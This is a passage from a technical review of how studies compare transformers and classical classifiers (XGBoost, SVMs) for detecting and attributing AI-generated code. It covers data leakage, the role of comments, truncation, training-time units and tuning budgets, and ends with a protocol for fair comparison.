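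The test on new tasks covered only CodeBERT, so we can't tell whether XGBoost would have lost more or less. On the five OpenAI models, CodeBERT was 5.6 points ahead of XGBoost. If CodeBERT lost four points on new tasks and XGBoost lost nothing, CodeBERT would still be ahead by about 1.5 points. Task overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it might explain a good part of it.

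### Splitting by group

The remedy is to assign each group of related files entirely to either the training set or the test set. For the JavaScript dataset, a researcher would draw 50 of the 250 tasks at random and put all their programs in the test set. With twenty generators, this stricter test would still use 10,000 programs, as many as before.

The validation set also needs its own tasks, because otherwise tuning favours settings that suit tasks seen in training. Anything else learned from the data, such as the TF-IDF vocabulary or the averages used for scaling, should come from the training tasks alone. Fifty tasks may happen to be unusually easy or hard, and cross-validation with whole tasks held out guards against this.

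The right group depends on what the files have in common:

| Kind of data | What related files share | What to keep together |
|---|---|---|
| Several models answering the same prompts | task, wording of the prompt | all programs for one task or template |
| Human code paired with machine versions | task, function names, documentation | each human file and all its machine versions |
| Human code from repositories | licence headers, project conventions, copied files | the whole repository |
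| Student code | assignment, starter code, personal habits | the assignment, the student or both |

If a human solution is in the training set and its machine-written counterpart is in the test set, the classifier has already been trained on much of the test file's content with the opposite label. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of prose, avoids this by keeping each author's writing in the same split as the model-written texts matched to it.

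Repositories can cause a worse problem than repeated tasks, because the repository a file comes from can reveal its label. Suppose a detection dataset has 100 files from one project, all written by people and all starting with the same licence notice. A classifier that memorises the notice will label all 100 correctly without learning anything about human code.

*Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) describes the same weakness in research on human programmers. In the usual datasets, each author's training and test files come from the same projects, and different authors work on different projects, so a classifier may recognise the project instead of the person. According to Tihanyi and colleagues, the classifiers in that study reached 98% accuracy on curated data but did much worse on more realistic collections.

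Splitting by date means testing a detector only on code written after its training code, which is how it has to work in practice. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports that common benchmarks for finding security flaws allow training on newer code and testing on older code. They also put code from a single commit (one saved set of changes) in both the training and test sets.

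The human code in detection datasets often predates ChatGPT, while the machine code is newer. The two classes can then differ in library versions and language features, and a classifier may learn to separate them by age. Comparing the two classes' imports and syntax before training would show whether this is a risk.

A classifier could also get many files in *CoDet-M4* right just by recognising their source, as described above. Orel and colleagues found signs of this when they used SHAP to examine their transformers on *AICD Bench*. The models relied too much on competition boilerplate such as `#include`, `#define` and `class Solution` to tell human from machine code. It is safer to take human and machine code for the same tasks from the same sources, in similar proportions, and to report accuracy separately for each source.

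Near-duplicates need their own step. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found that duplicated samples can significantly inflate the scores of programs that search code for leaked passwords and keys. For *AICD Bench*, Orel and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two files overlap, with a similarity threshold of 0.8. The quantity it estimates is

J = (token runs found in both files) / (token runs found in either file)

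Suppose two 200-token sorting programs differ only in array size. If the comparison uses runs of five tokens, each program has 196 runs, five of which contain the array size. Their Jaccard similarity is then J = 191/201 = 0.95, and deduplication would remove one of the two files.

Removing near-duplicates can't replace splitting by task, because two programs for the same task can share an approach and many names while having far less than 80% of their token runs in common. If researchers keep near-copies for what they show about style, as Bisztray and colleagues do, each group of copies should at least stay on one side of the split.

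### Comparing a random split with a grouped one

*Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) shows why the difference in scores between a random split and a split by task can be a misleading measure of leakage. The study tries to identify which student or contest entrant wrote a program. Its main test holds out one assignment at a time and trains on the rest, and it uses a random split with 30% test data as a diagnostic.

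The random split gave lower scores than holding out whole assignments in all ten comparisons that Horváth lists, although task overlap should have made it easier. For one set of student projects, accuracy was 0.187 with the random split and 0.292 with whole assignments held out. The likely reason is that the splits also differ in size and composition. In one dataset with seven assignments, holding out one leaves about 86% of the data for training, against 70% for the random split. With about six or seven projects per student, the lost training data may matter more than the overlap. To isolate the effect of leakage, the two splits should have training sets of the same size.

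Holding out tasks doesn't remove every shortcut either. In tests that both held out whole tasks, Horváth's classifiers identified the right contest entrant about 94% of the time on data from Google's Kick Start competition, but the right student only about 9% of the time from the code alone. Contest entrants often paste the same personal template of macros and input routines into every solution, and a classifier can recognise the template on a new task. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) also tests each author only on tasks left out of that author's training code, and removes comments that might contain authors' names.

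Horváth also suggests a way to check individual features:

I(f; L) − I(f; T)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive if feature f gives more information about the label L than about the task T. A low or negative score means the feature may be useful only because it identifies the task.

### Attribution on tasks the classifier has not seen

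Two studies that trained and tested on different tasks suggest that models do have recognisable styles. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked versions of DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT to write solutions to 2,869 LeetCode problems in C, Go, Java and Python. They trained on solutions to 2,641 of the problems and tested on solutions to the other 228.

On code without comments, their detector identified the right model 92.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. On C alone, it reached 96.2%, close to the 95.4% that Bisztray and colleagues reported for five generators on familiar C tasks. This suggests that much of that 95.4% would remain with a better split. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and all the LeetCode problems are short algorithmic exercises.

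Guo and colleagues built their detector on UniXcoder and designed it to ignore the task. A small network estimates the part of a file's vector that programs for the same task have in common, and the detector subtracts this part before it classifies the file. On Java code without comments, the subtraction raised accuracy from 92.65% to 93.17%, or about five more of the 912 test programs classified correctly. The gain was small, evidently because training on thousands of different tasks had already made the encoder rely mostly on cues that carry over to new ones.

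Guo and colleagues didn't test a classical classifier, but Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) did in *Style, Not Self*, a study mainly about whether language models recognise their own code. As a reference, they trained a logistic regression on the TF-IDF weights of short character sequences, using cross-validation with whole tasks held out. Given two models' solutions to each of 257 short Python problems, the classifier correctly identified which model wrote which solution for 74% to 100% of the problems, depending on the pair of models.

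They then removed comments, docstrings and type annotations, gave all local variables neutral names and standardised the formatting. The classifier was still right on 93% to 96% of the pairs involving GPT-5 and on 58% to 83% of the others. Some of the remaining signal is program length, since always attributing the longer program to GPT-5 was right on 68% to 86% of the pairs involving it, even after the clean-up.

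These percentages are not comparable with accuracy on single files. Choosing between two solutions to the same problem is easier, because the classifier only has to rank them. Barkhordar and Thapa also left out pairs that had become identical, up to a third of the total for some models.

### How much comments contribute

Bisztray and colleagues compared classifiers on C programs with and without comments. The table shows how accurately, in percent, each classifier told GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT.

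| Classifier | With comments | Without comments | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.31 | 93.68 | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.81 | 92.81 | 2.0 |
| BERT | 94.75 | 91.62 | 3.1 |
| DistilBERT | 93.81 | 91.00 | 2.8 |
| XGBoost | 92.2 | 89.7 | 2.5 |
| Random forest | 90.4 | 88.2 | 2.2 |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 88.9 | 84.2 | 4.7 |
| SVM, linear | 86.4 | 80.6 | 5.8 |
| Bagged trees | 84.9 | 84.7 | 0.2 |
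| kNN | 83.5 | 80.3 | 3.2 |
| Single decision tree | 77.1 | 74.2 | 2.9 |

Both kinds of classifier lose a similar amount when comments are removed. Bisztray and colleagues report a median drop of 2.5 points for the classical methods and 3.1 for the transformers, but the medians in their table are 2.9 and 2.4. The reported medians match the drops for XGBoost and BERT, so the researchers may have used those two models' results by mistake. They give no score without comments for CodeT5-Authorship, their best detector.

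Comments mattered more with five generators. Without them, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.65% to 85.45%, so its errors almost doubled. Models from different companies probably differ more in how they comment than two OpenAI models do. Only BERT was tested this way with five generators, so it is unknown how XGBoost would have scored or how the gap between the two kinds of classifier would have changed.

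The effect also appears on new tasks. The detector by Guo and colleagues averaged 98.4% accuracy on code with comments and 92.7% on code without them. In Python, the difference was 13 points (98.2% against 85.3%). The two sets contain different programs, because the prompts either forbade comments or demanded them. The commented programs therefore show how models comment on request, which may differ from how they comment unprompted.

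Comments are part of a model's style, so a classifier can legitimately use them. But anyone who wants to hide a program's origin can delete them, and Rahman and colleagues found that this can badly hurt a detector. A comparison should report scores with and without comments, with the classifiers retrained for each version. It should also report how a classifier trained on commented code scores on test files whose comments have been deleted.

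In the same C study, the largest effect of any structural metric was about 0.4 points, or around six of 1,600 test programs, which is well within chance. Structure may still be useful, because many of the metrics overlap and the classifier can lose one and get almost the same information from another. To measure what structure contributes, the researchers would have to remove all the structural metrics at once.

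A simple rule can show how accurate a single cue is. Barkhordar and Thapa tested rules such as "choose the longer program" on the same pairs as their classifier. Only seven of Claude Opus 4.6's 257 solutions had a docstring, while nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's did, so the rule "no docstring means Opus" was right 98.4% of the time. Without this baseline, a fine-tuned transformer with the same score would look impressive.

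The rule wouldn't work for Claude in general, since 98% of Claude Haiku 4.5's solutions have docstrings. It may not work for Opus either with a different prompt. The prompt for these problems allowed comments but didn't ask for them, and a prompt that asked for docstrings would probably have made the two models' solutions much more alike.

### Leftovers from the chat window

Some cues come from the way researchers collected the code. Chat models usually put code between two lines of three backticks and write the language's name after the opening backticks. If a script removes the backticks but not the name, the saved file begins with a line that contains only `python` or `java`.

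*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports such lines in about 5,000 of the competition's 500,000 training files. The paper attributes them to models imitating Markdown, the text format that uses these backticks, but a careless extraction script would leave the same lines. The cue occurs in only about 2% of the 262,000 machine-written training files, though it is concentrated in a few models, and the rates listed for individual models range from 36% to 87%. This would make some models very easy to recognise in an attribution test, for reasons unrelated to how they write code.

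To measure the cue's effect, the team submitted one detector that labels every file "human" and another that does the same except for files with a stray language name. The second scored 0.05 higher in macro-F1. If it flagged no human-written files, it must have caught about 5% of the machine-written test files. Adding this rule and another that flags files containing a lot of ordinary prose raised the score of the team's small decision tree from 65.62 to 67.35.

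The prose rule relies on a similar leftover, lines of plain language in a code file. The team trained a line classifier on code from Stack Overflow and chat messages from the streaming site Twitch, then used it to measure the share of plain-language lines in each file. They labelled a file machine-written if that share was above 30%. On the training data, this caught 10.3% of the machine-written files and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human ones.

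Barkhordar and Thapa found another leftover, a marker that stayed in the saved code. Their prompt asked models to put the code between an opening and a closing marker, but the model Codestral ended 79 of its 257 answers with a second opening marker. When GPT-5 was asked which of two programs Codestral had written, it was right 72.2% of the time on those 79 answers and 50.0% of the time on the rest, the same as guessing.

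Such rules are legitimate in a working detector, because a student who pastes an answer without reading it will leave the same traces. They distort a comparison of classifiers, because the scores then depend partly on detecting these leftovers. Transformers are likely to detect them without help, while a classical classifier does so only if one of its features happens to measure them. Guo and colleagues cleaned their data before training. They kept only the text inside the code block, discarded files in the wrong programming language and asked the model again, up to three times, if an answer failed a check.

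Reading a few dozen files from each class is a good first check for leftover surface cues. A linear model trained on token counts is also useful, because its largest weights show which tokens separate the classes most strongly. If one of those tokens is a language name, a marker or part of a licence notice, the data need cleaning before any serious comparison.

### JavaScript without its variable names

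Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers rely more on a program's deeper structure and data flow than on surface features, mainly because accuracy remained high after they altered the code. In one version, the tool Terser "mangled" the programs by replacing variable names with short ones. In another, they obfuscated the programs and then partly restored them, which they call deobfuscation. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how far XGBoost was behind the best transformer.

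| Generators | Version of the code | Best transformer | BERT | XGBoost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | original | 95.76 | 90.24 | 88.72 | 7.0 |
| 5 | mangled | 90.02 | 86.44 | 86.48 | 3.5 |
| 5 | deobfuscated | 89.92 | 84.08 | 86.48 | 3.4 |
| 10 | original | 93.60 | 89.56 | 86.60 | 7.0 |
| 10 | mangled | 89.68 | 86.24 | 84.80 | 4.9 |
| 10 | deobfuscated | 89.78 | 82.58 | 83.16 | 6.6 |
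| 20 | original | 86.79 | 81.99 | 75.78 | 11.0 |
| 20 | mangled | 83.61 | 76.61 | 73.29 | 10.3 |
| 20 | deobfuscated | 79.94 | 72.61 | 72.98 | 7.0 |

The paper's introduction gives 93% for mangled code, but no score in its results table is above 90.02%.

High accuracy after mangling can't be evidence that a classifier uses program structure, because XGBoost achieved it without access to that structure. XGBoost received only the TF-IDF weights of at most 400 tokens, so it had no information about token order, the syntax tree or data flow. Yet with five generators it lost only 2.2 points after mangling, compared with 5.7 for CodeT5-JSA, and it classified one more of the 2,500 mangled test programs correctly than BERT did.

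The likely explanation is that mangling leaves a lot of the surface intact. Take a typical line from a web server:

```javascript
res.status(500).json({ error: 'Internal server error' });
```

After mangling, it would look something like this:

```javascript
e.status(500).json({error:"Internal server error"});
```

Only the variable `res` has a new name. By default, Terser doesn't change keywords, the names of library functions and object properties, or text in quotation marks. A model that tends to use `async` functions, a particular library or certain wording in error messages would still be recognisable from word counts.

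The transformers' scores fell more, which suggests that they had been using some of what mangling removes, such as variable names, comments and layout. Mangling cut the best transformer's lead over XGBoost by about half with five generators but hardly reduced it with twenty. The remaining lead could come from structure, word order or rare tokens outside XGBoost's vocabulary of 400.

Tihanyi and colleagues also compared pairs of programs by three models for similarity in word sequences, syntax and data flow. On all three measures, programs by the same model were more alike on average than programs by different models. Tihanyi and colleagues call data flow the strongest signal because its average similarity was 0.21 higher within a model than between models. That is only slightly more than the difference of 0.20 for word sequences, while the difference for syntax was 0.16. In relative terms,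 word sequences separated the models best. Their average similarity was about six times as high within a model as between models (0.25 against 0.04), compared with about twice as high for data flow.

The training times in the results suggest that the researchers retrained every classifier on each version of the code. If so, the scores measure how much information about the generator remains after mangling, but not which cues a classifier trained on the original code had used. To identify those cues, they would have to train a classifier on the original code and test it on the mangled programs. They could test the structural claim directly by replacing every name and piece of quoted text with a placeholder, retraining, and comparing the result with XGBoost's on the same input. They could also train on syntax trees alone. Tihanyi and colleagues published the syntax tree of every program in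 the dataset but ran no experiments on them.

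## Making the comparison fair: context length, training budget and tuning

Published comparisons tend to mix two questions: which method separates the classes better when both see the same code, and which does better for the same time or money. The first matters to someone studying coding style, and the second to a university with limited hardware and time. Most studies answer neither clearly, because the transformer is usually given less of each file than the classical classifier but far more computing time.

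### What longer inputs did to the scores

In the *AICD Bench* experiments, Orel and colleagues gave the encoders 512 tokens but computed the TF-IDF weights from the full source text. A transformer that outperforms a TF-IDF model under those conditions does so with less input, and truncation is one possible reason if it does worse.

Three teams varied the number of tokens. The scores below are percentages from different tests and measures, so they can only be compared within a row.

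| Detector and measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, detection, macro-F1 on validation data | 94.6 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | | |
| DroidDetect-Base, detection, weighted F1 | | 91.90 | 96.25 | 99.18 | | |
| DroidDetect-Large, detection, weighted F1 | | 94.91 | 98.31 | 99.25 | | |
| DeBERTa-v3, two generators, accuracy | | | | 96.31 | 96.75 | 97.00 |
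| DeBERTa-v3, five generators, accuracy | | | | 94.25 | 94.02 | 94.15 |

Scores rise steeply up to 512 tokens and change little after that. With two generators, Bisztray and colleagues gained 0.69 points by extending DeBERTa-v3's input from 512 to 2,048 tokens. That is 11 programs out of 1,600, or about one standard error, and training took 152 minutes instead of 27. With five generators, the model with the longest window scored 0.10 points lower than the one with the shortest and took about seven times as long to train.

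Bisztray and colleagues suggest that the useful cues may sit mostly in the first 512 tokens, or that the model's design may matter more than its context length. A third possible explanation is that few of the C programs are longer than 512 tokens, in which case a longer window adds almost nothing but padding. A longer window can raise overall accuracy by at most the share of long files times the gain on those files. If 10% of the files exceed the limit and the longer window raises accuracy on them by five points, overall accuracy rises by only half a point, which is too little to detect in a test of 1,600 programs.

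DeBERTa-v3 is also a poor model for this test. It accepts longer inputs, but Bisztray and colleagues note that its developers optimised it heavily for 512 tokens, so a flat curve may only mean that it uses the extra tokens poorly. Longformer was designed for long inputs, and at 2,048 tokens it reached 95.00% on five generators, against 95.40% for CodeT5-Authorship at 512. The two models also differ in size, depth and pretraining, and the study did not run Longformer at 512 tokens to separate these effects from that of context length.

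Chauhan and Nur came closer to isolating the effect of length because they changed only the number of tokens that UniXcoder read. Going from 256 to 512 tokens corrected about 300 of the 100,000 validation predictions, a real but small gain. The validation files resemble the training data and are mostly short contest programs in Python. The 512 tokens were also the first 256 and last 256 of each file, so the result is weak evidence about a model that reads only the start. They give no scores by length for the test set, which has unseen languages and longer research code, so the extra tokens might matter more there.

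Orel and colleagues ran the DroidDetect test as a stress test, apparently by shortening the input to detectors they had trained on 512 tokens. If so, part of the drop at 128 tokens may come from the unfamiliar input length, and a detector trained on short excerpts might lose less. Even so, their base model was 3.75 points short of a perfect score at 256 tokens and only 0.82 points short at 512. These figures don't show the improvement levelling off by 512 tokens, and ModernBERT, the model it is built on, can read 8,192.

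Some detectors that Orel and colleagues tested without retraining got worse with more code. The score of the detector from *CoDet-M4* fell from 72.28 at 128 tokens to 61.68 at 512. Orel and colleagues think these detectors learned from shorter samples. That may be right, but the percentiles they cite for each dataset don't support it. Those percentiles almost certainly measure the width of lines in characters, not the number of lines in a file, since the 99th percentile for the *Droid* collection is 314 and the collection admits no file with more than 300 lines of code.

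The same study contains the best evidence on unequal input. CatBoost, using features that presumably cover whole files, averaged a weighted F1 of 90.02 over six languages. DroidDetect-Base, a fine-tuned transformer, scored 91.90 overall using only the first 128 tokens of each file, or about 20 lines of code. The two figures are slightly different averages, so it's safest to call them equal. At 512 tokens, DroidDetect-Base was far ahead. Shorter input handicaps the transformer, so it can't explain that lead.

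### How much of the code gets cut off

Whether 512 tokens is enough depends on the length of the files, which few detection papers report. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers that apply language models to security and found truncation to be a problem in more than a fifth of them. In its own case study, about 49% of functions with a security flaw were longer than 512 tokens and 29% were longer than 1,024. Complete files from the same projects would exceed the 512-token limit more often than single functions do.

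Typical file length can also differ between classes. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), which describes Ispas and Nisioi's competition system, reports a median of 801 characters for one class in the SemEval attribution data and 2,393 for another. At three to four characters per token, these medians are roughly 200 to 270 tokens and 600 to 800 tokens, so a 512-token window would fit a median file from the first class but truncate one from the second.

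Truncation makes the encoder lose more information about some generators than about others. It also hides a long file's full length, which is a clue to the generator. A line count gives a tree ensemble the exact length, whereas a truncated encoder can detect only that the file filled the window.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on Code Smell Detection* (2024) is a good example of how to check whether truncation matters. The researchers plotted token lengths and found that most samples fit within 512 tokens and almost all within 600. For each kind of code smell (a sign of poor design, such as an overlong method), they then read 50 positive and 50 negative samples that exceeded the limit and found that truncation had almost never removed anything critical.

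Reading samples works less well for detection, because nobody can see where a generator's style is concentrated. It is more useful to train a simple classifier on only the code that the encoder discards. If the classifier does no better than guessing, truncation is probably harmless. If it does well, the discarded code contains usable evidence, though some of it may repeat evidence in the code the encoder keeps.

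### Two ways to give both methods the same code

One way to give every model the same input is to cut each file once, before any tokeniser or feature extractor processes it. Tokenisers split code differently, so the same excerpt might come to 480 tokens for one model and 560 for another. It's best to cut at the end of a line and keep the excerpt short enough for every model in the comparison. The classical features, including line counts and TF-IDF weights, should then come from the excerpt alone.

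Cutting a file in the middle of a function leaves brackets open, and parsers such as Tree-sitter handle this by adding error nodes to the syntax tree. Researchers should leave those nodes out of the features, because an error node at the end is a sign that the file was long enough to be cut, and file length can help predict the class.

The second way is to let both methods use the whole file. The transformer scores the file in chunks, and the detector averages the scores. A 1,300-token file becomes chunks of 510, 510 and 280 tokens. A plain average avoids the bias against long human-written files that comes from giving extra weight to the highest scores. A long-context encoder avoids chunks but needs more compute per file.

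It's worth running both designs. Suppose a study gets these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| | Excerpt of 510 tokens | Whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94 | 95 |
| XGBoost | 87 | 91 |

Published comparisons usually test the transformer on excerpts and XGBoost on whole files, and the transformer leads by three points. When both models get the same input, it leads by seven points on excerpts and four on whole files. XGBoost gains more from the rest of the file because its features are averages and counts, which become more reliable as a file gets longer.

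Reporting accuracy by file length is useful even to a team that can run only one design. Both methods read all of a file of up to 510 tokens, so truncation can't cause a gap between them on those files. If the gap changes among the longer files, truncation is a likely reason.

### Training times, with the units checked

The next table gives training times in minutes and seconds for unaltered code. The last column shows each time divided by XGBoost's time in the same test.

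| Test | Classifier | Accuracy | Training time | Multiple of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, 5 generators | XGBoost | 90.80 | 0:57 | 1 |
| | CodeBERT | 93.52 | 80:40 | 85 |
| | CodeT5-Authorship | 95.40 | 185:55 | 196 |
| | Longformer | 95.00 | 604:42 | 637 |
| JavaScript, 20 generators | XGBoost | 75.78 | 8:31 | 1 |
| | CodeBERT | 85.87 | 25:08 | 3 |
| | CodeT5-JSA | 85.95 | 111:29 | 13 |
| | Longformer | 86.79 | 507:52 | 60 |

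Bisztray and colleagues write that XGBoost comes within 4.6 points of CodeT5-Authorship's accuracy with about 600 times less training time. The accuracy gap is right, but the factor of 600 matches the comparison with Longformer. CodeT5-Authorship takes 196 times as long to train as XGBoost.

Both papers mix units. The C study lists XGBoost's time in the two-generator test as 5.21 with no unit, but this is probably in seconds. The five-generator test has 2.5 times as many programs, and XGBoost builds five trees per round for five classes but only one for two classes, so the larger test needs roughly 12.5 times the work. At that rate it would take about 65 seconds, close to the 57 seconds in the table. If 5.21 meant minutes, the smaller test would have taken more than five times as long as the larger one.

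The JavaScript paper by Tihanyi and colleagues lists times of 595.40 for XGBoost and 507:23 for Longformer on mangled code with twenty generators. The XGBoost figure must be in seconds, because 595 seconds is just under ten minutes and XGBoost took 8 minutes 31 seconds on the original code. Reading both figures as minutes would wrongly make XGBoost the slowest classifier in the study.

With twenty generators to tell apart, XGBoost trained only three times as fast as CodeBERT, so the claim that classical methods are hundreds of times faster to train doesn't hold in that setting. With 400 rounds and twenty classes, XGBoost had to build 8,000 trees, each from 40,000 programs. CodeBERT's training time depends on the number of programs and hardly at all on the number of classes.

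Training time depends on settings and hardware as much as on the method. CodeBERT took about 0.30 seconds per training program in the C study and 0.04 in the JavaScript study, where it was about eight times as fast. Tihanyi and colleagues trained with 16-bit numbers and adjusted the batch size to fill the memory of an 80 GB A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. With similar settings, the factor of 196 for C might have been closer to 25.

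These times probably cover training alone. The classical features in the C study came from Joern, a code-analysis tool, which also takes time to run on thousands of programs. The figures don't include failed experiments or the time needed to classify new files, which matters a great deal to a university that screens every submission.

In the JavaScript experiments, Longformer trained for 20 times as long as CodeBERT and classified 92 more programs correctly out of 10,000. These results favour CodeBERT when computing cost matters.

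### Numeric precision and the order of the models

Computers usually store a model's weights as 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format that Tihanyi and colleagues used, bfloat16, covers the same range of values in much larger steps. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.008. Calculations are much faster but involve more rounding.

For CodeT5-JSA, 16-bit training took about a ninth as long as 32-bit training. The resulting loss of accuracy probably explains why the figure for twenty generators is 88.5% in the paper's abstract but 85.95% in its results table. The difference is smaller with ten generators, at 94.6% in the abstract and 93.60% in the table.

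The choice of numerical precision can change which model ranks first. The paper calls CodeT5-JSA the best model overall, but at equal precision Longformer was slightly ahead with twenty generators, and nobody has reported Longformer's 32-bit score. A comparison should use the same numerical precision for all the neural models and state it next to the scores.

### Unequal tuning

The classical classifiers in the JavaScript study received TF-IDF weights for at most 400 tokens. A list that short has room for keywords and common function names but probably not for the less common libraries and phrases that might distinguish one generator from another. *AICD Bench* started from 5,000 n-grams. If XGBoost's training time grows in proportion to the number of columns, a vocabulary of 4,000 would take about 85 minutes, still less than the 111 that CodeT5-JSA took. The linear SVM trained in 12 seconds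 and could have handled a far larger vocabulary. It is unknown how much of the 11-point gap with twenty generators a larger vocabulary would close, but testing this would take little compute.

Tihanyi and colleagues redesigned their own model's classification head because the original lost accuracy as the number of generators rose. They replaced the GELU activation function with tanh and added a second dropout layer. On deobfuscated code with twenty generators, these changes raised accuracy from 72% to 79.94%, while XGBoost scored 72.98%. Without the redesign, the paper's main transformer would have finished slightly behind XGBoost. XGBoost ran for 400 boosting rounds, the same setting that the earlier C study used for two and five generators. Tihanyi and colleagues describe no comparable search for XGBoost or the other transformers.

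A score below random guessing suggests that a baseline isn't working. On the four-way task in *AICD Bench*, where random guessing has a macro-F1 of 20.34, CatBoost scored 22.45 with TF-IDF features and 3.09 after Orel and colleagues added syntax-tree features. Half of the test files came from new sources, which may explain part of the drop, but a tree ensemble can normally ignore features that don't help. Orel and colleagues say they weren't aiming for the best possible scores, so their classical results are weak evidence about what those methods can do.

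Choosing a model on the same programs used to score it can also inflate its score, and the researchers in the C and JavaScript studies probably did this. If someone tries ten equally good settings, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. With 4,000 programs and 95% accuracy, that is about half a percentage point, more than the 0.4 points that separate CodeT5-Authorship from Longformer. The bias is smaller if the ten settings mostly get the same programs wrong.

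Single training runs are another weakness, because they give readers no idea how much a score depends on the random seed.

Careful tuning may narrow the gap between classical methods and transformers, but it didn't close it in *CoDet-M4* or the study by Suh and colleagues. Both tuned their classical baselines, and their best classifiers using hand-crafted features still finished well behind a fine-tuned transformer.

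### An older case of a tuned baseline

Software engineering went through a similar argument before large language models existed. In 2016, researchers trained a convolutional neural network to predict how closely two Stack Overflow questions were related. It took 14 hours to train and clearly beat an SVM. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Easy over Hard*, went back to the SVM and tuned it with differential evolution, a search method that breeds new settings from old ones:

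candidate = a + F × (b − c)

Fu and Menzies tuned an SVM by combining three settings from the current pool, a, b and c, into a new candidate, a + F × (b − c), where F is a constant below 1. If the values of the SVM's C parameter in the three are 10, 30 and 20 and F is 0.7, the candidate's value is 17. The candidate replaces an old setting if it scores better. After ten minutes of tuning, the SVM beat the neural network on most measures, with 1/84 of the computing time. Fu and Menzies concluded that researchers should test any computationally demanding method against a simple one that they have tuned properly. They also cite a survey of 57 studies that used a popular topic-modelling method, only four of which had explored tuning it.

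The result partly held up when *Prediction of Relatedness in Stack Overflow* (Xu, Shirani and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on a larger, cleaner dataset. Both methods' F1 scores fell by more than 20%, and the tuned SVM was again slightly better. The SVM had been faster in the original study, but it now ran much slower than the network. Its tuning time grew sharply as the training data increased beyond the original 6,400 pairs. A lighter SVM called SimBow, from a 2017 competition, gave similar accuracy in far less time than either method.

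The neural network in that dispute learned its task from scratch on top of simple word vectors. Today's encoders are extensively pretrained, so the finding that an SVM can match a neural network doesn't automatically apply to them. The finding about computing time still applies. A method that runs quickly on a few thousand files can be slow on half a million, so a fair comparison has to measure computing time at the relevant dataset size.

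### How much training data each method needs

A learning curve plots the score against the number of training files. Bisztray and colleagues found that about 2,000 C programs per generator would have given roughly the same accuracy as 4,000 in the test with five generators, so someone collecting a similar dataset could need only half as many programs.

I would not generalise that number. The C programs come from 300 templates, so 2,000 programs already include an average of six or seven answers by each model to each template, and more programs from the same templates add little new information. Adding new tasks might keep improving the classifier well past 2,000 programs.

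Whether a learning curve looks flat can also depend on the measure. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a detector that uses language models with adapters, which are small trained add-ons such as those LoRA produces. With a tenth of the training data, its AUC fell by only 0.055. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written code, the share of machine-written code it caught fell from 47% to roughly 28%. When false accusations must be rare, it is better to draw the curve for detections at such a threshold, because judging by AUC, most of the data would seem unnecessary.

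A comparison of methods needs a curve for each one, showing performance against training set size. A tree ensemble with a few dozen features improves little after a few thousand files, whereas a transformer with over 100 million weights may go on improving. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much labelled code the user has, and a test at a single training size would miss this.

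### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Split the data by task into training, validation and test sets before training anything, and put the test set aside.
2. Count tokens in every file with each model's tokeniser. Report the median and the 90th percentile for each class, and the share of files that exceed each model's limit.
3. Decide whether the study is about equal input or equal cost, and write the choice down before seeing any results.
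4. Prepare two versions of the data, one with the same excerpt of each file for all the classifiers and one with whole files.
5. Set a tuning budget for each method in hours or in trials. Count the time for extracting features.
6. Search for settings using the validation set only. For XGBoost, vary the vocabulary size, the number and depth of the trees, and the learning rate. For a transformer, vary the learning rate, the number of epochs and the classification head. List the ranges.
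7. Train the best setting of each method again with five random seeds, and use the same numeric precision for all the neural models.
8. Repeat the final training with a quarter and a half of the training data.
9. Score the test set once. Report the mean and the spread over the seeds, the false positive rate, and the results by file length.
10. Publish every training time with its unit, the hardware, and each classifier's output for every test file, so that others can run a paired test.

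Step 6 raises the question of how many trials are enough. If a search picks settings at random, the chance that at least one of n trials lands among the best 5% of all settings is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Twelve trials give a 46% chance, 36 give 84% and 60 give 95%.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to compare XGBoost and CodeBERT on a dataset the size of the C test with five generators (16,000 training programs). From the published times, the team estimates that one training run takes 57 seconds for XGBoost and 80 minutes 40 seconds for CodeBERT. To save time, it tunes CodeBERT on a quarter of the data, at about 20 minutes per trial. It also assumes that scoring whole files in chunks makes CodeBERT's training take 1.5 times as long, and that the settings it finds for excerpts will also work for whole files.

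| Work | XGBoost | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Search on excerpts | 60 trials, 57 min | 36 trials, 12.1 h |
| Final training on excerpts, five seeds | 5 min | 6.7 h |
| Search on whole files | 60 trials, 57 min | none |
| Final training on whole files, five seeds | 5 min | 10.1 h |
| Learning curve at a quarter and a half of the data, five seeds | 4 min | 5.0 h |
| Total | 2.1 h | 33.9 h |

At an assumed $4 an hour for a machine with two GPUs and $0.50 for one without, the transformer's share costs about $136 and XGBoost's about $1, so cost doesn't justify leaving the classical baseline untuned. The transformer is more likely to get too few tuning trials. Tuning it on a quarter of the data is risky, since the best learning rate for 4,000 programs may not be the best for 16,000.

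This budget suits the question about equal input. To compare the models at equal compute time, the team could give XGBoost all 34 hours, enough for more than 2,000 runs or for much larger vocabularies. Or it could limit CodeBERT to XGBoost's 2.1 hours, enough for two small trials and one full training run.

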